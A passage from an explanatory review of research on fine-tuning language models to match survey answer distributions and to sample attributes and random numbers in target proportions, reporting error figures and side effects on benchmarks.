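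Fine-tuning reduced the same model's divergence from about 0.38 to 0.24 on an unseen Pew survey of global attitudes. The largest model Cao and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, and both projects used models that are now old. The leading commercial models may have lower divergence before fine-tuning, but researchers usually can't access their weights.

Huang, Li and Shao (2025) raise a version of the circularity problem in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning mostly fits the distributions in the training data, so its results are seldom more accurate than those data. If the training data are a small sample of the target population, one could use the sample itself instead. Their method adds a stage that trains the model on how answers shift from one kind of respondent to another. They report that it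 reduced the real data required by 53% to 69% across five public surveys. That is a much larger reduction than PPI achieved, though the method still needs real answers from the survey in question.

### Training a model to sample

A model may also have learned the right shares but fail to match them when it generates answers. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this for descriptions of people in 39 British and American occupations. The targets were either gender ratios from labour statistics or an even split by gender, race or sentiment.

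The model first generates a special token that stands for an attribute, such as "female", and then the rest of the response. One part of the training uses KL divergence to bring the token's probability to the target. If 21% of American software developers are women, the "female" token should come up in 21% of runs. The other part rewards text that fits the token, so that the model describes a woman after generating "female".

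For Qwen2.5-7B, the average error in an attribute's share fell from 0.267 to 0.085. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions reduced it to 0.135. Stating the proportions in the prompt raised the error to 0.311, and DPO raised it to 0.333. When the target was an even split between men and women, DPO's error was 0.500, which means the model gave the same gender every time. This loss of variety is much what one would expect from preference training, because rewards sharpen a distribution.

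Jiang and colleagues also trained models on the British occupations and tested them on the American ones, most of which were new to the models. Qwen2.5-7B's errors stayed low, at 0.078 for the real ratios and 0.050 for the even split. For the two Llama models, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the even split. It failed more clearly on longer texts. When the models wrote stories about a day in someone's life, it hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's gender errors, which stayed between 0.26 and 0.38, though it improved the balance of positive, negative and neutral stories. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

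The method requires a known target and access to the model's weights. Someone who has both could instead have a program draw "man" or "woman" in the target proportions and put the word in the prompt, but the comparison doesn't include this alternative.

Baldelli and colleagues concede that when the distribution is known and the answers can be listed, a random number generator takes less compute than their method and is exact. They wanted models that sample well when nobody can list the answers, as with a request for a random city. Their training data contain no human answers, only 1,988 prompts, each a request for one random number from a specified distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread.

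One version of the training teaches the model the exact probability of each next token. Suppose the target assigns probability 0.2 to 10, 0.3 to 12 and 0.5 to 20, and each digit is a token. The first digit should then be 1 half the time, and after a 1 the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The other version trains on numbers drawn from the target. It worked about as well but took about ten times as many training steps.

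Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 families of distributions that were not in the training data and on new settings of the families used in training. The error in the samples fell by a median factor of two to four. Even when they picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat both fine-tuned versions only for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model.

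The skill carried over to some requests in ordinary language. 8 of the 12 models gave a significantly larger share of different answers when asked repeatedly for a random animal, name or landmark. But more varied answers don't necessarily match a population's, and the experiment included no survey questions. This training could help a model that can describe a group's answers but samples from them badly, though it can't teach the model what the group thinks.

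The training also made many of the models worse at other tasks. Scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, fell substantially, perhaps because the training had taught the models to give bare numbers without working anything out. GPT-OSS-20B's combined score on five benchmarks fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with the first version of the training and to 0.39 with the second, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.68 to 0.72 with both.
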